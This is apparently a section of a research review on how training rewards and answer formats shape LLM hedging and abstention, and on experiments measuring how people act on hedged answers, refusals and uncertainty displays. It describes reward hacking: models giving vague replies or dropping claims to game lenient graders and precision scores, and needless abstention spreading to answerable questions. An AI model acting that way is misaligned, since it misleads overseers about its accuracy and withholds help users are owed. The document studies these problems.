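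A made-up case shows what such leniency does to training. Let the error penalty λ be 3, and suppose a grader marks a vague reply as correct 20% of the time and as an abstention otherwise. The average rewards are:

| Reply | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest "I don't know" | 0 |
| Vague reply | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 |
| Plain answer with probability *p* of being right | 4*p* − 3 |

The vague reply always scores higher than the honest flag. It also scores higher than a plain answer whenever *p* is below 0.8, because 4 × 0.8 − 3 = 0.2. A model that maximised this reward would never output "I don't know". It would answer plainly when it was at least 80% sure and vaguely otherwise. The reader would lose the flag and any plain answers with *p* between the intended threshold of 0.75 and 0.8.

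The error penalty also lets the grader stop this. With λ = 3, if the grader marks one vague reply in 15 as wrong and still accepts 20% as correct, the average score for vague replies falls to 0.2 − 3/15 = 0, which is no higher than the score for the flag. With λ = 1, it would have to mark one in five as wrong.

### Saying less in long answers

The same pressure exists when a model writes several paragraphs instead of a single fact. Developers often score longer text by factual precision, the share of its claims that a checker can confirm. If a biography makes 20 claims and the checker confirms 16, its precision is 80%. If the model keeps only the five safest claims, precision may rise to 100%, but the reader learns far less.

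*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes this kind of reward hacking and reports that in many earlier studies, training for factual precision tended to make answers shorter and less detailed. Rewarding detail does not solve the problem by itself, because a model can then add true statements that have little to do with the question. Using another language model to judge the facts is also unreliable, since the judge can hallucinate. More careful checking methods are often too slow to score the many replies that training requires.

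This is strong evidence that models trained for precision leave things out. It is weaker evidence that they hedge more, since a shorter text may state every remaining claim plainly. Omissions and hedges leave a reader looking for a particular date in much the same position, but only a hedge shows that something is uncertain.

Developers have tried several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it discourages | What can still go wrong |
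|---|---|---|
| Reward for detail | Very short replies | Irrelevant padding |
| Reward for relevance | Padding with unrelated facts | A judge has to decide what is relevant |
| Penalty for length | Long or repetitive replies | Saying too little |
| Reward for general quality | Unreadable or unhelpful replies | Replies that please the judge |

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses two earlier training methods as baselines, both with a KL anchor. One combines a factuality score with rewards for detail and relevance to avoid overly short replies. The other checks a reply against retrieved documents and gives a pass or a fail. This is simpler, but a reply with fewer claims still has fewer ways to fail.

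*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance, which avoids some of the slow checking during training. The checklist can in principle expose omissions as well as errors. The method adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. The length penalty and the reward for detail correct opposite faults, so a developer who uses both has to balance them.

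### What an exact flag settles

Short answers allow a stricter approach. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a model 1 point if its answer exactly matches the reference, 0.1 for a refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for any other answer. A reply loses 0.2 if the program cannot extract an answer from it. If the reference is "1908", the vague answer "early twentieth century" earns 0, which is less than a refusal earns. The drawback is that a correct answer in different words can also fail to match. For long answers, the paper uses a language model as judge instead.

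Tan and colleagues had no fixed sentence or reserved token to search for, so to count abstentions by two of their models, they had two other language models sort the replies into answers, claims that a question was unanswerable, and other abstentions. If the grader counts only an exact flag as an abstention, the model can't earn credit for one by writing something that merely resembles it. But vague answers can still earn credit unless the grader is equally strict about everything else. In the made-up case above, the vague reply would still earn 0.2 if the grader kept accepting one in five as correct.

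Exact matching also leaves an incentive to flag too many questions. At λ = 3, a model that answers a question correctly half the time loses 1 point on average. Flagging the question brings that loss to zero at once, whereas raising accuracy above 75% may take a lot of training. Damani and colleagues warn that a model which learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them, and so never learn to solve them. Abstention can also spread to questions that the model already answers well, as it did in the collapse that Che and colleagues studied. Exact matching doesn't reveal this, because a needless "I don't know" looks the same as a justified one. To find the needless ones, a developer has to make the model answer the flagged questions and check how many it gets right.

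## How people act on hedged answers

Faithfulness scores and training rewards compare a model's wording with its confidence or with the right answer, so a model can get a perfect score for a hedge that no reader acts on. A hedge prevents a mistake only if it changes what the reader does. Experiments with human readers suggest that this depends less on how the hedge is worded than on which answers are hedged.

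### A partner who can't see the board

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a game in which a person and an AI model rebuild a pattern of four blocks. The person, called the Helper, sees the pattern. The model, called the Worker, sees 24 similar-looking pieces and places one at each step. The Helper may ask for "the pink spiral piece" without knowing there are two, one clockwise and one counter-clockwise.

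The Worker in these recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picked the intended piece only about 36% of the time. It often just repeated the Helper's description, so its replies gave little sign of a mistake.

The researchers showed the exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who judged each move from the Helper's position. They rated how likely the move was to be correct and how confident the Worker sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, have it changed, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each person saw one of five versions of the same moves.

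| Version | What the Helper gets | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted | Apparent confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The Worker's original message | 78% | 79% | 86 |
| Described | The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% | 86 |
| Hedged | The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 59 |
| Self-hedged | The description, plus hedges where the model was unsure | 50% | 60% | 57 |
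| Visible board | The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% | 83 |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. Precise descriptions let them compare the chosen piece with the one they had asked for, which reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points. Well-placed hedges reduced it by another 21 points, so hedging accounts for only half of the total fall from 78% to 36%.

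Both steps were statistically significant, though the second only just (p = 0.049). Hedges also widened the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong moves by 16 points. That result remained significant after correction for the comparisons on this measure, but not after the stricter correction across all measures. The Hedged and Visible board groups did not differ significantly in decision quality, but groups of about 42 people are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

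Since 36% of moves were correct, the acceptance rates imply that Helpers made the right decision about 42% of the time with the original messages, 56% with descriptions and 67% with well-placed hedges. The partner was wrong so often that a Helper who challenged every move would have been right 64% of the time, only about three percentage points less than with well-placed hedges.

### The same words on different moves

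The Hedged and Self-hedged versions used the same wording but placed the hedges differently. In the Hedged version, the researchers used the right answers to put hedges only on wrong moves. No real product could do this, because a system that could identify the wrong moves could correct them instead. In the Self-hedged version, hedges appeared wherever the model's uncertainty exceeded a fixed level.

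The table compares the two with the Described group, which saw the same moves without hedges. It shows the share of moves that people accepted.

| Type of move | Oracle: no hedges | Oracle: hedges | Model's own: no hedges | Model's own: hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% | 34% | 57% | 41% |
| Correct, with a hedge | – | – | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, left unhedged | 51% | 37% | 56% | 62% |
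| Correct, left unhedged | 79% | 74% | 69% | 72% |

The oracle's hedges significantly lowered acceptance of the wrong moves they marked, from 59% to 34%. The drop from 57% to 41% with the model's own hedges was not significant. Poelitz and colleagues did not separately test the drop from 87% to 49%. Across all correct moves, the model's own hedges lowered acceptance by 18 points, which was also not significant (p = 0.09).

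Comparing the two hedged groups directly gives firmer evidence. The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong moves was 27 points smaller when the model placed the hedges, a significant difference. The wording can't explain this, because hedged wrong moves sounded about equally doubtful in both versions, with confidence ratings of 36 and 34. People responded to misplaced hedges much as they did to good ones because they couldn't tell them apart.

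The study also concludes that self-placed hedges "can do more harm than good", but this is less certain. The gap in acceptance fell from 21 points with descriptions alone to 10 with these hedges, and a difference that large could be due to chance.

The experiment was also a hard test for self-placed hedges. Of the 42 moves marked as uncertain based on the model's own uncertainty, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well. The experiment therefore compares perfect hedges with nearly uninformative ones, and most real systems probably fall in between.

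### Sure of the wrong piece

The researchers measured the model's uncertainty by asking it, in a separate query, for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one. They took a wider spread of probability across the pieces to mean greater uncertainty.

This measure worked well when the instruction was vague. As instructions went from very specific to "Place the next piece", the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and the measured uncertainty roughly doubled. The measure worked badly when look-alike pieces were added to the board, which raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the uncertainty. The model often chose one wrong piece with almost as much confidence as it had chosen the right one, rather than spreading its confidence over several similar pieces. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning has the same weakness when all ten sampled answers share a mistake.

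The problem persisted in newer models. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with a rule that adds a hedge whenever uncertainty is above its median. The rule would have hedged 57% to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of correct ones.

A model could ask a question instead of hedging. GPT-5 did so on about 17% of turns with images, and more often when the recorded Worker had gone wrong (22%) than when it had been right (11%). The other two models rarely asked questions, and did not reliably ask them on the difficult turns.

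### "I'm not sure, but…"

In an earlier experiment, hedges placed at random still helped. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. For two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…" or "It's not clear, but it seems…".

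The table shows how often people's own final answers were correct.

| Group | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Some with "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| Some with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly raised people's overall accuracy, from 63.9% to 72.8%, and lowered their agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Most of the gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong, though people who saw no AI answers still did much better on those questions.

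In this experiment, the group that saw first-person hedges was more accurate than the group that saw none. Within a group, people did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers. Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment as one in which hedging did not improve accuracy, but that is true only of the comparison within a group.

The results of the two experiments probably differ because of what people could do when they doubted an answer. Kim and colleagues let participants follow links and search the web, and those who saw first-person hedges reported using their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A needless hedge therefore mainly wasted some of their time. Most Helpers in the puzzle could not see the board, so they had to judge the move from the message or challenge it, and a needless hedge often made them miss a correct move.

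Even with web search available, people were less accurate when the AI hedged a correct answer. Impersonal hedges lowered their accuracy from 95% to 83%, while first-person hedges lowered it by only about three points.

### What readers miss in a fluent answer

Readers have little idea how reliable an unhedged answer is, even when the model's internal probabilities are informative. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, based only on the model's explanation. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

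In pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the models assigned a higher probability to the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the ordinary explanations favored the correct one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, these readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

A second experiment varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones.

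The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across those experiments, when participants departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Readers can use a well-placed hedge to decide which answer to check, but they gain little if they can't check it.

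### Do readers get used to hedges?

Within a single session, the evidence suggests that seeing hedges makes people warier in general, though they may stop noticing hedges if a model uses them constantly. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges on half of the answers got 44% of questions right when the answer they were shown was wrong and unhedged, against 33% in the group that never saw hedges. In the puzzle, the oracle's hedges made even the unhedged moves sound less confident, and acceptance of the unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%.

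Readers may also take the absence of a hedge as reassurance. When the model placed its own hedges, people accepted slightly more of the wrong moves it had left unhedged (62% instead of 56%). This difference may be due to chance, but readers could easily make this mistake if they assume that the model hedges every uncertain move.

With repeated use, people can learn how informative a signal is. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's guesses about which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, each with a confidence percentage. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge the guesses only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. After each of 50 rounds, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

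With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. They learnt equally well with an underconfident one. They had more difficulty with an AI that was more often right when it reported low confidence. Of the people who faced it, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy in the later rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. By the end, their judgements hardly depended on the AI's confidence.

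This is encouraging for models that are consistently too bold or too timid, but the conditions were unusually favourable. An ideal observer could have used the percentages to judge 97% of the guesses correctly, and everyone got immediate feedback. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a law seldom find out so quickly whether it was right. The dot experiment took about nine minutes and the puzzle study about 24, so neither shows the effect of reading "I'm not sure" every day for months.

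### Coloured words, bars and percentages

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which claims are doubtful. *U-Lens* (2026) describes the reader's task as locating the uncertainty, evaluating it and responding to it. Highlighting individual words could in principle make the uncertainty easier to locate.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how 192 people act on displays of an AI's uncertainty, using eight medical questions, half of which the AI answered incorrectly. One group saw each word shaded in red according to the model's uncertainty about it. A second saw a single red bar for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. A fourth saw no uncertainty information.

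| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 56% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% | no significant change |
| One bar | 66% | 62% | no significant change |
| Diagram of steps | 67% | 65% | 32% |

No display improved accuracy. The shaded words significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about six points whether its answer was right or wrong. One possible reason is that the shading showed how predictable each word was, not whether the claim was true. For example, a model may give a word in a true sentence a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, yet give a false date a high probability.

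The diagram led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because the scores seemed like a substitute for checking. Villavicencio and colleagues calculated each kind of score by a different method, so the results reflect the quality of the scores as well as how they were displayed. They did not test verbal hedges, so we can't tell from the experiment whether highlighting works better or worse than "I'm not sure".

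In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Different versions indicated confidence with labels, percentages, bubbles or wording, or gave sources. These signals had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once people learnt whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever signal they saw.

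Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest that the effects are weak partly because people interpret confidence percentages differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

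Verbal hedges cause similar disagreement. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of how confident 10,000 AI-written sentences sounded. They kept only the 12,762 ratings that fell within one standard deviation of the average that careful raters gave for the same level of confidence. Careless rating explains part of the exclusions, but the rest suggest that people interpret a model's "I would guess" quite differently.

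### Better decisions, worse reviews

Participants in the puzzle study preferred the messages that misled them most. Afterwards, they rated how smooth the interaction had been from 1 to 5, giving the original messages 4.1, the well-placed hedges 3.3 and the visible board 3.0. In the study by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges improved accuracy but reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called it "very non-committal".

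These preferences can influence how models learn to write. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of replies and then train a model to produce the kind that people prefer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined data sets of such comparisons in *Relying on the Unreliable* and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. A developer who chose among the puzzle messages by their smoothness ratings would pick the originals, and people accepted 78% of the wrong moves that came with those messages.

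## How people react when a model declines to answer

People like a chatbot less when it hedges, but they still get an answer. When it declines to answer, they have to look elsewhere, decide for themselves or go without. A rating of the reply doesn't capture how much worse off this leaves them, because that depends on what they do next.

### Rated below false answers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 everyday questions each, such as what happens if you swallow gum. The replies seemed to come from a live AI system. Each person saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group, and half of the remaining replies were false. A refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question." Two of the groups also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting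 information.

The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, people liked them less than false answers. Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 among people who saw four refusals was not significant. A reason may help partly because it makes clear whether the system lacks the knowledge or is following a rule.

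People rated correct answers as more accurate than false ones, at about 3.9 versus 3.1. But 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, so many people probably thought the false answers were at least partly right. The averages can't show whether people who spotted a false answer still preferred it to a refusal.

The experiment also made refusals look bad, because the system declined questions that any search engine can answer. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" is an unconvincing reason for not saying whether tap water is safe to drink. People may be more forgiving when the question hasn't been studied and a human expert would decline too.

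The participants rated the system's answers as no more accurate, and no more confident, when it sometimes refused. Readers could reasonably trust a model's answers more if it abstains when unsure, because the answers it does give should be more reliable. In this study, however, the researchers had placed the refusals without regard to difficulty, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so the participants were right not to trust them more.

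Refusals also did not significantly change how people rated the system as a whole on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness, except among people with a strong dislike of uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher, and they were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Making a model guess more often to please them would expose them to errors they are especially likely to miss.

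Participants rated refusals lowest but supported them in principle. When they were asked afterwards whether it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information, their average rating was 4.1 out of 5.

### What a model would learn from these ratings

The ratings can be converted to the scale used for the error penalty λ, where a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. Among people who saw two unexplained refusals, a correct answer scored 2.53 points more than a refusal, and a false answer scored 1.76 more. Dividing both by 2.53 puts the false answer at about +0.7, which corresponds to a penalty of λ = −0.7. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering then earns on average

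$$p + 0.7\,(1-p),$$

which is at least 0.7 even when *p* is zero. Ordinary accuracy grading gives a wrong answer nothing, but these ratings would pay the model for one. A reason for the refusal improves matters only a little, since a false answer is still worth about +0.6 in the group that saw two explained refusals.

Nahar and colleagues give the example of a rater who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. The rater may prefer "State College", which is wrong, to "I'm not confident enough to answer", even while suspecting an error. Training on many such preferences would teach a model to guess.

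If satisfaction were the only reward, training would favor wrong answers over abstaining. A developer can counter this by also checking answers against known facts, but on this scale the penalty for an error would have to exceed 1.76 rating points before abstaining earned a higher reward than an answer certain to be wrong. TruthRL's three-valued reward avoids the problem by leaving satisfaction out.

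The experiment doesn't show that people are better off with the false answers, because nobody in it had to act on a reply. In the puzzle study, people gave the best ratings to the messages that misled them most. Researchers have to observe people making decisions to find out whether an abstention helps.

### Advice on six decisions out of eight

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

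One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and on two of decisions three to six they saw only "No advice available." For the last two decisions, both groups received the same kind of advice, which always recommended a good option the participant hadn't chosen. The researchers counted how often people switched to it.

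After exclusions, the analysis covered 455 people. The researchers classed as experts the 115 who rated their own financial skill highest, although they were not necessarily finance professionals.

| | Advice every time | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts: accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else: accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts: mental burden (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
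| Everyone else: mental burden (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Selective advice raised acceptance by 15 percentage points among self-rated experts and lowered it by five points among everyone else. The difference between these two effects was significant, but the five-point fall on its own was not. An average over all users would have hidden most of this difference. How skilled people felt predicted their response to selective advice, but the quality of their first choices did not.

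Wolczynski and colleagues explain the pattern by the effort it takes to deal with advice. People who trust their own judgement have to weigh each recommendation against it, so they have less work when they get fewer recommendations. This doesn't help people who find the decision itself hard, because without a recommendation they have to solve the problem alone.

The burden ratings fit this account, but they explain only a small part of the effect. The researchers estimate that lower burden raised acceptance among self-rated experts by about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total rise of 15. They found almost no remaining direct effect of selective advice, but they assumed that this effect is the same for everyone, so a rise among experts and a fall among others could have cancelled out. People also rated their burden after making all the decisions, and those who had disagreed less with the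 AI may have remembered the task as easier.

Selective advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice more than it increased their interest. When their first choice was poor, experts in the selective group accepted advice 61% of the time before the first abstention and 67% afterwards. In the group that always received advice, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the same period. These figures come from only 182 decisions. The group that always received advice had also twice been recommended an alternative good option where the selective group saw no advice, which might have irritated people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that the number of disagreements caused the decline.

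The computer chose at random when the AI would abstain, so the abstentions were unrelated to the AI's ability to answer well. All the advice was sound, including what the AI would have given on the two decisions where it abstained. This lets the experiment isolate how people react to occasional abstention, but it leaves out the main reason for building a model that abstains, which is to remove its worst answers. "No advice available" also differs from "I don't know", because under the instructions participants had read, it could just as well mean that they didn't need help.

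### Clinicians and missed cases

An experiment with clinicians comes closer to real use because the system withheld the predictions that seemed likely to do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged written patient cases with AI predictions, with some of those predictions withheld, or without AI. Withholding predictions partly offset the damage inaccurate ones did to the clinicians' treatment decisions.

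Learning that the AI had abstained on a case also changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. They made significantly more false negative errors, meaning they missed something that was there. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, a message such as "the system could not assess this patient" should work better than an empty field.

### When an answer is always on offer

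A model that never abstains can also make its users less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could skip any of them. Some could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

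The researchers counted blanks, nonsense and replies such as "I don't know" as withheld answers, but they counted tentative guesses such as "green?" as answers.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
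| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the model's answers must have replaced some correct ones. This result hardly changed between experiments 1a to 3, where people had to ask for the AI's answer, and experiment 4, where it appeared automatically. People with AI were also much more confident. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

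When money was at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and a withheld one earned nothing. This is the scoring rule with λ = 1. At the rates in experiment 3, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, about 3 cents without it, and nothing by leaving them all blank.

The payments did make people somewhat more careful. In experiment 3, they asked the AI for help on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and withheld 8% of their answers instead of 2%. The researchers had predicted that having AI would weaken the payments' effect on withholding, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

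Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly, so someone used to such a model has some reason to trust its answer when they can't remember one themselves. People with a reliable assistant could reasonably say "I don't know" less often. The rise in their confidence is harder to defend when the answer concerns an obscure detail they couldn't check from memory.

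These experiments don't show whether people would have said "I don't know" more often if the model had, because it never abstained. Abstaining would at least have given them no wrong answer to copy, unlike a hedge such as "probably green".

### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to treat an uncertain prediction when a person makes the final decision. The system can hide the prediction or show it with a yellow warning. The warning is either present or absent, but it works as a hedge because the person still sees the prediction. The paper analyses United Kingdom law using hypothetical loan and sentencing decisions, and is not an experiment.

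In their examples, both designs use the same trigger. The system estimates the probability *p* that, for instance, a borrower will repay, and calculates its entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. A cut-off of 0.9 would flag every prediction with a probability between about 0.32 and 0.68. Entropy is the same for the coin and the village railway station, so it fails to distinguish them, as hedge words do.

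The same cut-off can affect groups very differently. Suppose a lender has long records for most borrowers but short or incomplete ones for a minority. Predictions for the minority will tend to be less certain, so the cut-off might flag 30% of them and only 10% of the others. If the system hides flagged predictions, minority applicants are three times as likely to have a loan officer decide without its help. They may wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. Two equally creditworthy people can therefore go through different procedures because the model was trained on less data about people like one of them.

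Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think that hiding predictions would be hard to justify under this test, because a lender has less drastic options, such as correcting the model's probabilities for each group or keeping the prediction and adding a warning. They consider the warning easier to defend, since every applicant goes through the same AI-assisted process and the officer loses no information.

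Whether a warning also leads to better decisions is a separate question. Hiding a prediction makes sense only if people judge uncertain cases better on their own. Suppose the model's uncertain predictions are right with probability *m*, an officer alone is right with probability *h*, and the officer follows a share *a* of the predictions without being able to tell good ones from bad. With a warning, the officer's accuracy is

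$$a\,m + (1-a)\,h,$$

which is higher than *h* only when *m* is higher than *h*. If *m* is 0.60, *h* is 0.55 and the officer follows 70% of the predictions, accuracy is 58.5% with the warning and 55% without the prediction. If the officer alone would be right 65% of the time, the warning brings accuracy down to 61.5%. An officer who can tell which uncertain predictions to doubt has more to gain from seeing them.

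A warning can also do harm. Sargeant and colleagues worry most that the model will tentatively predict that an applicant will repay, and the officer will see the warning and refuse the loan anyway. If officers do this more often to minority applicants, the warning hurts the people it was supposed to protect. They cite research that found that most human overrides of such predictions either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

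In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as the score came with five written warnings. Critics doubted that the warnings would make judges more sceptical, because judges had little way to evaluate the program and the score would still influence them.

A chatbot's abstentions can be uneven in the same way. A loan applicant whose prediction the system hides still gets a decision from an officer, but a chatbot user who reads "I don't know" may have nobody else to ask. The search agents that Zhang and colleagues trained could leave people who ask about minority cultures in this position more often than other users.

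### Flags and hedges on the same questions

No experiment seems to have compared a flag with a verbal hedge on the same questions, using the same trigger for both. The closest is *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used real data from wildlife conservation and varied what people were told when an AI system deferred to them. Telling them that the system had deferred, without showing them its prediction, significantly improved their accuracy. This favours the flag, but the study used a classifier, not a chatbot that could hedge verbally. The result also seems to conflict with the experiment in which clinicians missed more when they knew that the AI had abstained.

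The experiment by Kim and colleagues allows a rougher comparison. People who saw no AI answers did about as well as those who saw AI answers with first-person hedges, but nobody told the first group that a model had tried and failed to answer, and the hedges were placed at random.

A direct test would take the questions on which one model's confidence falls below a threshold and show them to three groups of people. One group would see a plain answer, another a hedged answer, and the third a flag in place of an answer. The test would need to let people search for an answer themselves, then record their final decisions and how long they took. A flag that sends people to a reliable source may work better than a good hedge, but when they have no source to consult, even a doubtful answer may be better than none.
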